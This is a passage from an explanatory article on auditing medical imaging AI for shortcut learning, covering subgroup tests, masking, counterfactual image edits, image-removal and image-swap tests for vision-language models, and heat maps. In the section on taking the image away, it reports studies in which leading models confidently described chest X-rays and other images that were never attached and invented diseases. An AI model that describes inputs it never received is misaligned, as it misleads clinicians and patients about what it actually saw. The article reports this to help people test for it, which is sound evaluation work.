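The package approximates this with 20 detection methods, and the researchers benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings and labels. Some train probes, some group similar images, and others compare outcomes between patient groups. The package then counts how many methods flag the attribute.

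The researchers first tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings in which some of the numbers were shifted by a known amount between two groups. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but the smallest shift, of 0.2 standard deviations, then went undetected.

They then looked for information about patients' sex, age and race in vision encoders, including RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, the encoder in MedGemma. The images came from two public chest radiograph collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

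| Collection | Attribute | Flags from all 13 methods | Flags without the three unreliable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 7 encoders | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CheXpert, 7 encoders | Age and race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 4 encoders | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 4 encoders | Age and race | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Even the adjusted counts may be too high. A fourth method always raised false alarms on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's embeddings are larger, with 768. Without that method, only one of the remaining nine flagged race in RAD-DINO's MIMIC-CXR embeddings. The count also doesn't show how strongly an encoder represents an attribute. Only 6 of the 13 methods flagged sex, although a probe could predict sex from the same embeddings almost perfectly.

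ShortKit-ML seems more useful for choosing what to test next than for passing or failing a model. Cajas and colleagues did not test it on drains or scanners, and they caution that a flag does not prove that a model relies on the shortcut.

### Finding suspects without labels

Both tools need labels for the suspected cue, but grouping images by similarity can suggest cues that nobody has labelled. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to detect an enlarged heart. They sorted 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using the classifier's predictions and features from a separate, non-medical vision-language model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age, sex and X-ray view.

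The comparison somewhat favours the discovered groups, because the classifier's predictions helped define them. The worst group consisted mostly of images the classifier had called positive, which largely explains why sensitivity in that group was 98% and specificity was 2%. Another poorly performing group was associated with pacemakers, which are a plausible shortcut, although only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Two groups with similar recorded details differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and the researchers could not explain why. A radiologist would need to examine such images before anyone could identify a cue.

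### Assembling test images in four groups

Once the auditor has a suspect, the test set needs all four combinations of disease and cue. For pneumothorax and chest drains, they are:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Treated patients, usually easy to find | Untreated patients; low sensitivity here is the main danger |
| No pneumothorax | Often patients whose lung has re-expanded; extra false alarms here suggest reliance on the drain | Most other patients; gives the ordinary false alarm rate |

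Extra false alarms in patients with a drain but no pneumothorax are a clearer sign that the model relies on the drain. Lower sensitivity in patients without drains could also occur because untreated pneumothoraces are harder to see.

The groups should be as similar as possible in other respects. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns against unexpected differences between subsets, such as one age group having a different mix of scanners. Groups can also differ in which hospitals their patients come from. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, all 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients with chest radiographs came from one hospital and most Asian patients came from another, so the researchers also compared race groups within each hospital.

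Two of the four groups are usually rare, so the auditor has to collect extra cases from them, and the test set no longer has the same mix of patients as the ward. Sensitivity and false alarm rates within each group are still meaningful, but overall accuracy and the share of alerts that are correct do not apply to the ward.

### Where cue labels come from

Few datasets record drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of tube labels called NEATX. Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, studied annotation guides, then independently labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from the NIH collection. They kept the 3,543 for which both were certain. They also labelled four types of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, another public collection.

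For drains in PadChest, the non-experts' labels agreed with the existing labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Software had extracted most of the existing labels from reports, so this does not measure agreement with experts who looked at the images. In a stronger check, a detector trained on the non-expert labels reached an AUROC of 0.896 on held-out NIH images that a radiologist had labeled for drains.

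NEATX labels drains in NIH images only where the dataset records a pneumothorax, so it covers only the top row of the four-group table. Cheplygina and colleagues also warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

Random labelling errors make a shortcut look smaller. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% with a drain and 60% without. If 30% of the images labelled "no drain" contain one and 10% of those labelled "drain" do not, the measured sensitivities are 69% and 87%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, if the errors are unrelated to the model's answers,

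measured gap = true gap × (1 − *f*₀ − *f*₁)

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the shares of wrong labels in the "no drain" and "drain" groups.

Other errors can exaggerate the gap. If annotators overlook drains in poor-quality images, and the model also misses pneumothoraces in those images, its failures will be counted in the "no drain" group. If a report omits a small remaining pneumothorax in a patient with a drain, the disease label will be wrong, and a correct alert will count as a false alarm and look like evidence of a shortcut. Having radiologists check every image in the two rare groups is therefore worthwhile.

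### How many patients the test needs

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured in *n* patients is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model is right for 14 of 25 patients, its accuracy is 56%, with a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) = 0.099, or about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 75%, so the model could be poor or fairly good.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty when a small group gives an extreme result. If the model is right for all 25 patients, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 89% would also get all 25 right about one time in 20.

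Comparing two groups adds their uncertainties together. With 25 patients in each group and accuracy near 56%, the standard error of the gap is 14 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, *z*₂ is 0.84, and for a 90% chance it is 1.28.

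| True accuracy in the two groups | Patients per group, 80% chance of detection | Patients per group, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 56% and 66% | 370 | 495 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 | 263 |
| 56% and 76% | 85 | 113 |

The same calculation applies to sensitivity, counting only patients with the disease. In the invented hospital, 20 of every 1,000 radiographs show an untreated pneumothorax, so an auditor would have to search about 18,500 radiographs to find 370 such patients, assuming one radiograph per patient. With only 100 untreated patients and a sensitivity near 56%, the standard error of the gap stays at 5 points or more, however many treated patients the auditor adds.

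These numbers refer to patients because several images of one person are not independent evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients instead of treating every image as independent, the gap expected by chance was typically 1.4 times as large for sensitivity and 2.1 times as large for the false positive rate.

Even if a model works equally well for several groups, chance will produce some gap between the best and worst results. In MIMIC-CXR, the median AUROC gap between race groups was 0.060, compared with about 0.046 expected by chance. A typical gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant result there does not rule out a smaller real difference.

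## Testing the model from the outside

In an outcome-based test, the auditor changes the patients, the image or the question and records what happens to the answers. Most of these tests need only permission to run the model, so internal inspection is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something they miss.

### Results by subgroup

Comparing error rates between groups works only for labelled cues, and a gap can have several causes. A classifier may do worse in older patients because it uses age as a shortcut, because the disease looks different in them, or because their labels are less reliable.

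In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) describe a way to tell these explanations apart. They trained image classifiers to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in the NIH radiographs. A linear model could estimate a patient's age from a classifier's final activations with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, so the classifier encoded some information about age, though a network trained only to predict age reached an error of 6.4 years.

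To measure unfairness, the researchers fitted one logistic curve to show how sensitivity changes with age and another for the false positive rate. If β₁ and β₂ are the slopes of the two curves per year of age, the unfairness score is

*s* = (|β₁| + |β₂|) / 2

A score of 0 means no steady trend with age. A score of 0.02 means the odds of a positive answer change by about 22% per decade, because *e*^(0.02 × 10) = 1.22.

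They then retrained the classifier with a second output that predicted age from the same activations. Multiplying this output's training signal by a positive number increased the information about age in the activations, while multiplying it by a negative number reduced it. The researchers used 25 multipliers with five random starting points each, producing 125 models that encoded age to different degrees. If age is a shortcut, unfairness should rise as the encoding gets stronger. A larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation between that error and *s* points to a shortcut.

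The researchers repeated this on two altered training sets, made by leaving out some of the images.

| Training set | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (*p* = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.116 (*p* = 0.22) |

The test responded to the planted bias as it should, and it showed that a model's encoding of age reveals little by itself. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average *s* was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for those trained on the balanced set and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on the biased set.

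Brown and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert radiographs and varied how strongly the classifiers encoded race. Those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.469, positive here because encoding was measured by AUROC). This result goes beyond earlier findings that models can detect race, because it links the encoding to unequal errors.

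A skin classifier gave a less clear result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its *s* for acne was between 0.058 and 0.076. But the correlation was only −0.177 (*p* = 0.07), and the researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. However, −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and *p* also depends on how many models the researchers chose to train. The acne result is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier did not use age.

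The method needs the training data, labels for the attribute, and enough computing power to train the model many times. It tests a way of training rather than a single finished product, so a hospital that has bought a model usually cannot use the method.

### Results at other hospitals

An external test misses cues that the sites share, as DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study warned, so the choice of site matters.

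At a second hospital where 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, the hypothetical drain detector will again have a sensitivity of 80%, and the test will appear successful. In an emergency department where only 10% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, its sensitivity will be 10%. An auditor would learn more from testing at one hospital that differs in the practice suspected of creating the shortcut than at five similar hospitals.

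A drop in performance at a new hospital may mean the model relied on a shortcut, but the hospital may also label the disease differently, treat milder cases or use scanners that blur the real signs. Researchers need further tests, such as hiding parts of the image, to separate these explanations.

### Masking parts of the image

If a model can still detect a lung disease after someone has blacked out the lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this with DenseNet-121, a common design of image classifier, on 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest. They prepared five versions of the images:

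- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained separate models on each version. For effusion, every kind of model reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 on test images masked the same way as its training images. For pneumonia, the models that never received the rectangle around the lungs still reached at least 0.74. Simple models given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must have held further clues.

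A model trained on images without lungs can learn only from the rest of the image. Models trained on full images could also learn from the lungs, yet for all five findings tested they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. On the lung-only images, their scores for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) were near or below chance.

Part of this can be explained without shortcuts. Fluid can collect outside the lung outline, and an enlarged heart lies between the lungs. Blacking out the lungs still leaves their shape visible. Cut-out lungs on a black background are also unlike anything in the training data, which could make a model less accurate even if it normally relies on the lungs.

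To check whether real signs of disease remained, the researchers asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. Of the 35 findings in images without lungs, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. This makes it more likely that the models used cues with no medical meaning, although one reader and 35 findings are not much evidence. The researchers also could not identify the cues by masking the images.

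Sourget and colleagues then tested the models on full images from NIH. If the cues outside the lungs were specific to PadChest, the models trained without lungs should do badly there, and they did, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. But the models trained on cut-out lungs did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Poor external results therefore did not distinguish models that could use only the surroundings from models that could use mostly the lungs.

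The researchers ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. As one would hope, models that received only the disc scored 0.78, while those trained and tested without it scored 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle around it was missing. But masking cannot detect shortcuts inside the region it treats as legitimate, which here is the disc.

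The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in images of eyes with glaucoma. At the smallest enlargement, the AUROC of the disc-only models rose to 1.0. The models had apparently learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma, a shortcut that masking the area outside the disc would not have revealed. Doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, and disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Disc size also varies between populations, so this shortcut could cause more errors in some of them.

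### Editing the image

A more precise test changes one thing in an image and keeps the rest. Ordinary image editing can easily add or remove the skin patches and side markers described earlier. To add or remove signs of a disease, researchers use generative models. The results are called counterfactual images because they show how the same patient might have looked with or without the finding.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding to each of a set of radiographs with no reported abnormality, then ran four chest X-ray models on the original and edited images. Two were image classifiers and two were foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. If a model judges each finding by its own signs, adding fluid in the lungs should not raise the model's score for a hernia.

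In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. A foundation model called Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers suggest that the models learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease, because sicker patients tend to have several.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the edits. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images between them and judged 93% realistic. For the six findings that the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of images when the researchers had requested fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% when they had requested something else. If an edit has enlarged the heart, a higher score for that finding is correct. Higher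 scores for unrelated findings are better evidence of a shortcut, though Cooke and colleagues warn that edits may leave traces that models can detect but people cannot see.

One remedy is to copy most of the original image back after the edit. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, combine the original image *x* and the generated image *y* using a mask *A*, which is 1 where the edit should appear and 0 where nothing should change:

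final image = (1 − *A*) × *x* + *A* × *y*

Where *A* is 0, the original pixels are unchanged. The average change in areas that the edit was supposed to leave alone fell from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. Of 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding, 93.5% produced the right change with acceptable quality and no unwanted changes. But the formula cannot guarantee that the mask covers the right area, and a finding and a device often overlap. For an audit of the drain shortcut, the most useful edit would remove a pneumothorax and leave the drain, which would supply one of the two rare groups in the four-group test set.

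Masks do not help with changes that affect the whole image, such as the X-ray view or the patient's age. For these, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator with separate settings for view, sex, age and presence of effusion, and in one dataset for the presence of a device. Text-controlled editors tend to repeat associations from their training data, so a request for one change may also produce others.

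Separate settings reduce this problem but may not remove it. When Xing and colleagues changed only the view, a checking classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of images but the patient's original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be the classifier's errors. Where they are not, the edit changed the effusion along with the view, and an auditor could mistake the model's correct response for a shortcut. Xing and colleagues also regenerated images with every setting unchanged. Running the audited model on such images shows how much its score changes because of the generator alone.

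### Taking the image away

Because a VLM can answer some questions from their wording, as the MedQA-MM audit showed, an auditor should also test it without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a structured report with normal findings for a chest X-ray that did not exist, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to invent disease, including heart attacks and skin cancers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may have changed, but a hospital can easily repeat the test. The test matters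 in practice because an image upload can fail without anyone noticing.

The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were towards the top of that range.

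These ratios include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. But GPT-5.1 did better than chance without images on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions with five options. It answered 44% correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing and 65.5% when it had the images.

To test how well a model could answer from text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that patterns in the questions give away many of the answers, but it is not evidence that the VLMs relied on those patterns. The small model was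 trained on questions from the same source, and the radiologists were reading images instead of looking for regularities in the wording.

The wording of the test can also affect the model's score. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. An auditor who uses such an instruction may underestimate how many questions the model can answer from text alone.

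Discarding every question that a model can answer without the image removes questions it got right by luck or from medical knowledge, including many that it would also have got right from the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this for three models, they lost 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the questions left in a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The researchers therefore use the remaining questions only to compare those three models with each other.

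Better questions can avoid much of the problem. *RadImageNet-VQA* describes a benchmark of 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images. In its multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options are plausible diseases of the same body part, so recognising a knee doesn't help a model choose between knee injuries. One option is always "no pathology seen". Without images, the models' accuracy fell to about 25% on multiple-choice questions, which is chance level with four options. On open-ended questions it fell to between 2% and 10%, below the text-only scores on the two older question sets.

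That figure is low partly because the questions are hard. Even with the image, the best model named the disease correctly in only 30.6% of open-ended questions, and most scored below 20%. The multiple-choice result is therefore more convincing. *RadImageNet-VQA* shows that careful question design can remove most clues from the text, but it does not remove clues in the images, such as drains or scanner noise.

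Accuracy without an image also depends on a model's default answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three VLMs then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy was the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no", so it did not measure how they use a real radiograph.

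### Swapping the image

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore built their main test around real radiographs. They kept the question fixed and replaced the image with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the new patient has the same status for the finding, so a correct answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new patient has the opposite status, so the answer should change.

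The researchers tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. Five were VLMs, and two were text-only controls that received the question but no image. The eighth was a set of simple classifiers built on RAD-DINO's frozen encoder, which received the image but no text. The questions included 1,852 that asked whether a finding was present, and only these had an opposite label to swap in. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report matched the image.

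Three measures summarise the swaps, all based on questions that the system first answered correctly:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage of answers that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change: SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

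MedGemma-1.5-4B's answer should stay the same in same-label swaps, and it did in 76.1% of them (the UAR). It should change in opposite-label swaps, and it did in 53.5% of them (the OFR). The SSP is the OFR minus the percentage of same-label swaps in which the answer changed, or 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6. A system that gives the same answer whatever the image has an SSP of 0, and a perfect one has 100.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
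|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifiers, image only | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

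LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B sometimes changed its answer, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The other three VLMs used the image, but they left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the image made the opposite answer correct. On 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital, every system fell into the same category.

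Accuracy alone would have hidden some of this. The text-only version of MedGemma-27B outscored two VLMs that received the images. It usually answers "yes", so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than every VLM that used the image. LLaVA-Med always answers "yes", so it gets every such question right.

On the 1,976 questions that nobody can answer reliably without the image, Gemma-4-26B had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and the text-only MedGemma-27B 53.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

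The averages also hide large differences between findings, so a hospital that wants a model for one disease needs the result for that disease. For pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the RAD-DINO classifiers and the three VLMs that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. For atelectasis, three of these four systems changed only 2% to 6%.

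Two radiologists answered the same kind of question about 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had an advantage because they viewed the images at 512 × 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 × 224. On a second set of 80 cases, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

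Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers. A black rectangle of the same size changed 5.6% when placed in a far corner and 15.3% when placed in a comparable part of the chest, so hiding the marked area had a larger effect than the disturbance alone. But a low rate would not have proved that the model relied on a shortcut. When the two radiologists read masked images, 38.4% of one's correct answers changed, but only 13.3% of the other's did. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, and the two radiologists who rated a sample of 120 boxes judged only 58 and 47 of them accurate.

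Swaps require only a few thousand extra questions and one label per finding, with no access to the model's internals. But they measure less than they may seem to. A correct answer should stay the same after a same-label swap and change after an opposite-label one, so MedGemma-1.5-4B was right about 76.1% of the first set of replacement images and 53.5% of the second. The average is 64.8%, and SSP is that average on a different scale (2 × 64.8 − 100 = 29.6). SSP is thus a form of accuracy that gives no credit for answers based on the question but still gives credit for answers based on a drain in the image.

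### When the model also receives a report

A model may use the image when it has no report but neglect it when it has one. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) swapped the images in 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases, usually for another radiograph of the same patient, and put 14 questions about each case to MedGemma-27B, once with the original report in the prompt and once without. The swap changed 20.94% of answers without the report and 4.26% with it.

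The swap altered the label for the finding in question in only about a fifth of the trials, so most answers should not have changed. More worryingly, with the report present, answers changed about as often when the label was the same (4.81%) as when it was different (4.30%). Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

A report that describes the current image is good evidence, so a model is not always wrong to follow it, but a report may also be out of date. The labels in this study came from the reports, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues could measure how sensitive the model was to the image but not whether its answers were visually correct. A swap test has to use the same inputs as the clinic, because a model that passes with only a question and an image may still ignore the image when it also receives last week's report.

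### A cue that nobody has labelled

Suppose the invented drain detector answers questions about pneumothorax, nobody has labelled the drains, and every test hospital uses them in the same way. Results by age and sex can look even, because drains may be equally common in each group. Results at the other hospitals match the original ones. Showing the model only the lung area does not worsen its results, since a chest drain usually crosses that area. Nobody tests the model on images with the drains edited, because nobody suspects that it relies on them.

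The detector would also pass the swap test, even though it never analyses the lung. It correctly classifies 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 98% of those without, so with replacement images drawn at random from the same patients, its SSP would be 80 + 98 − 100 = 78, nearly twice the highest score in the table.

An auditor could still find this shortcut from the outside by reading the model's errors, as the radiologist did in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. An internal tool needs to offer some advantage over that fairly easy check, except when the cue is something a person would probably not notice, such as scanner noise.

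## Heat maps and attention heads

To look inside a model, auditors usually start with a heat map, which scores each part of the image by its importance for an output. In transformer-based models, including most VLMs, they also examine attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Both methods are quick, and a radiologist can look at the results without anyone first labelling the suspected cue.

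### How a heat map is computed

The simplest heat map is a gradient. For an image *x* and a class score *S*, such as the score for pneumothorax, it is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

In a gradient map, each pixel's value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel in the image became slightly brighter. These maps tend to look noisy, and several variants are designed to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the layers.

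Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears. If *A*ₖ is one of these grids, Grad-CAM gives it a weight and then adds the grids together:

*w*ₖ = average of ∂*S* / ∂*A*ₖ over all positions in the grid

map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

The maximum removes areas that count against the class. For a 224-pixel image, the grids in DenseNet-121 are 7 × 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image, which makes it look more precise than it is.

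*An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) calls Grad-CAM the most widely used method of its kind in medical imaging. In a typical use, described in *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest radiographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. They gave the maps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5 and noted attention to an artefact in 9% of them. But a map can look plausible without describing what the model does.

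### What an attention head does

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. Every layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. To update token *i*, a head gives every token *j* a weight:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the head computes from the two tokens. The weights for each *i* add up to 1. The head then outputs Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *v*ⱼ is the information it extracts from token *j*.

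Many classifiers have an extra token that collects information for the final answer. In each head, this token's attention weights over the image patches can be used directly as a heat map. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers to estimate how information travels from the image to that token.

The attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it extracts there, which depends on the value vector *v*ⱼ, or whether later layers use it.

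### Early checks on convolutional classifiers

The best-known checks of heat maps date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly concern convolutional image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the minimal requirement that a map explaining a model should change when the model does. They replaced the learned weights of networks trained on everyday photographs, digits and clothing with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when no learned weights remained.

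In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced maps that looked much like those of some popular methods.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and passing it isn't either, because a map can change when the model changes and still highlight the wrong area.

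*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings in CheXpert. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark. The best combination of method and model was Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% worse than the human benchmark. Its hit rate, the share of images in which the heat map's brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% worse.

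The classifier detected support devices, a category that includes tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on a device in only 35.7% of images. If Grad-CAM often misses a tube when the model's task is to find tubes, an auditor can't count on it to reveal a drain that the model uses to detect pneumothorax. However, Saporta and colleagues note that poor localisation may come from the model or from the map. The classifier might have recognised devices partly from other signs of a very sick patient.

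Agreement with radiologists is also the wrong measure of a heat map's accuracy when the model relies on a shortcut. If a model identifies pneumothorax by detecting chest drains, an accurate heat map should highlight the drain and miss the outline of the pneumothorax.

### Trials with planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut avoids this problem because the researchers know what the map should show. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand radiographs and to grade arthritis from knee radiographs. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur to the training images of one class. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They compared these models with normal ones, for which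 the figure was below 10%.

The researchers then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that marked only the cue. A score of 1 means the two are identical. These are the results for the tag, which was visible in every test image:

| Method | Hand: model relies on tag | Hand: normal model | Knee: model relies on tag | Knee: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
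| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly in models that did not use it as in models that did. An auditor with only one model can't make this comparison, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence on its own that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM.

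They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a model with a planted shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had similarly reported that users did not convincingly reject a faulty model, even though heat maps correctly marked a planted background behind birds and dogs.

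*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal a shortcut nobody knows about in advance. Trials that test this compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut, but a hospital auditing a finished product has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested Grad-CAM and five other explanation methods on classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert radiographs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. For testing, they used only images in which adding the cue reversed the prediction, so they knew the model relied on it. They measured what share of the cue's pixels were among the 10% that each method scored highest.

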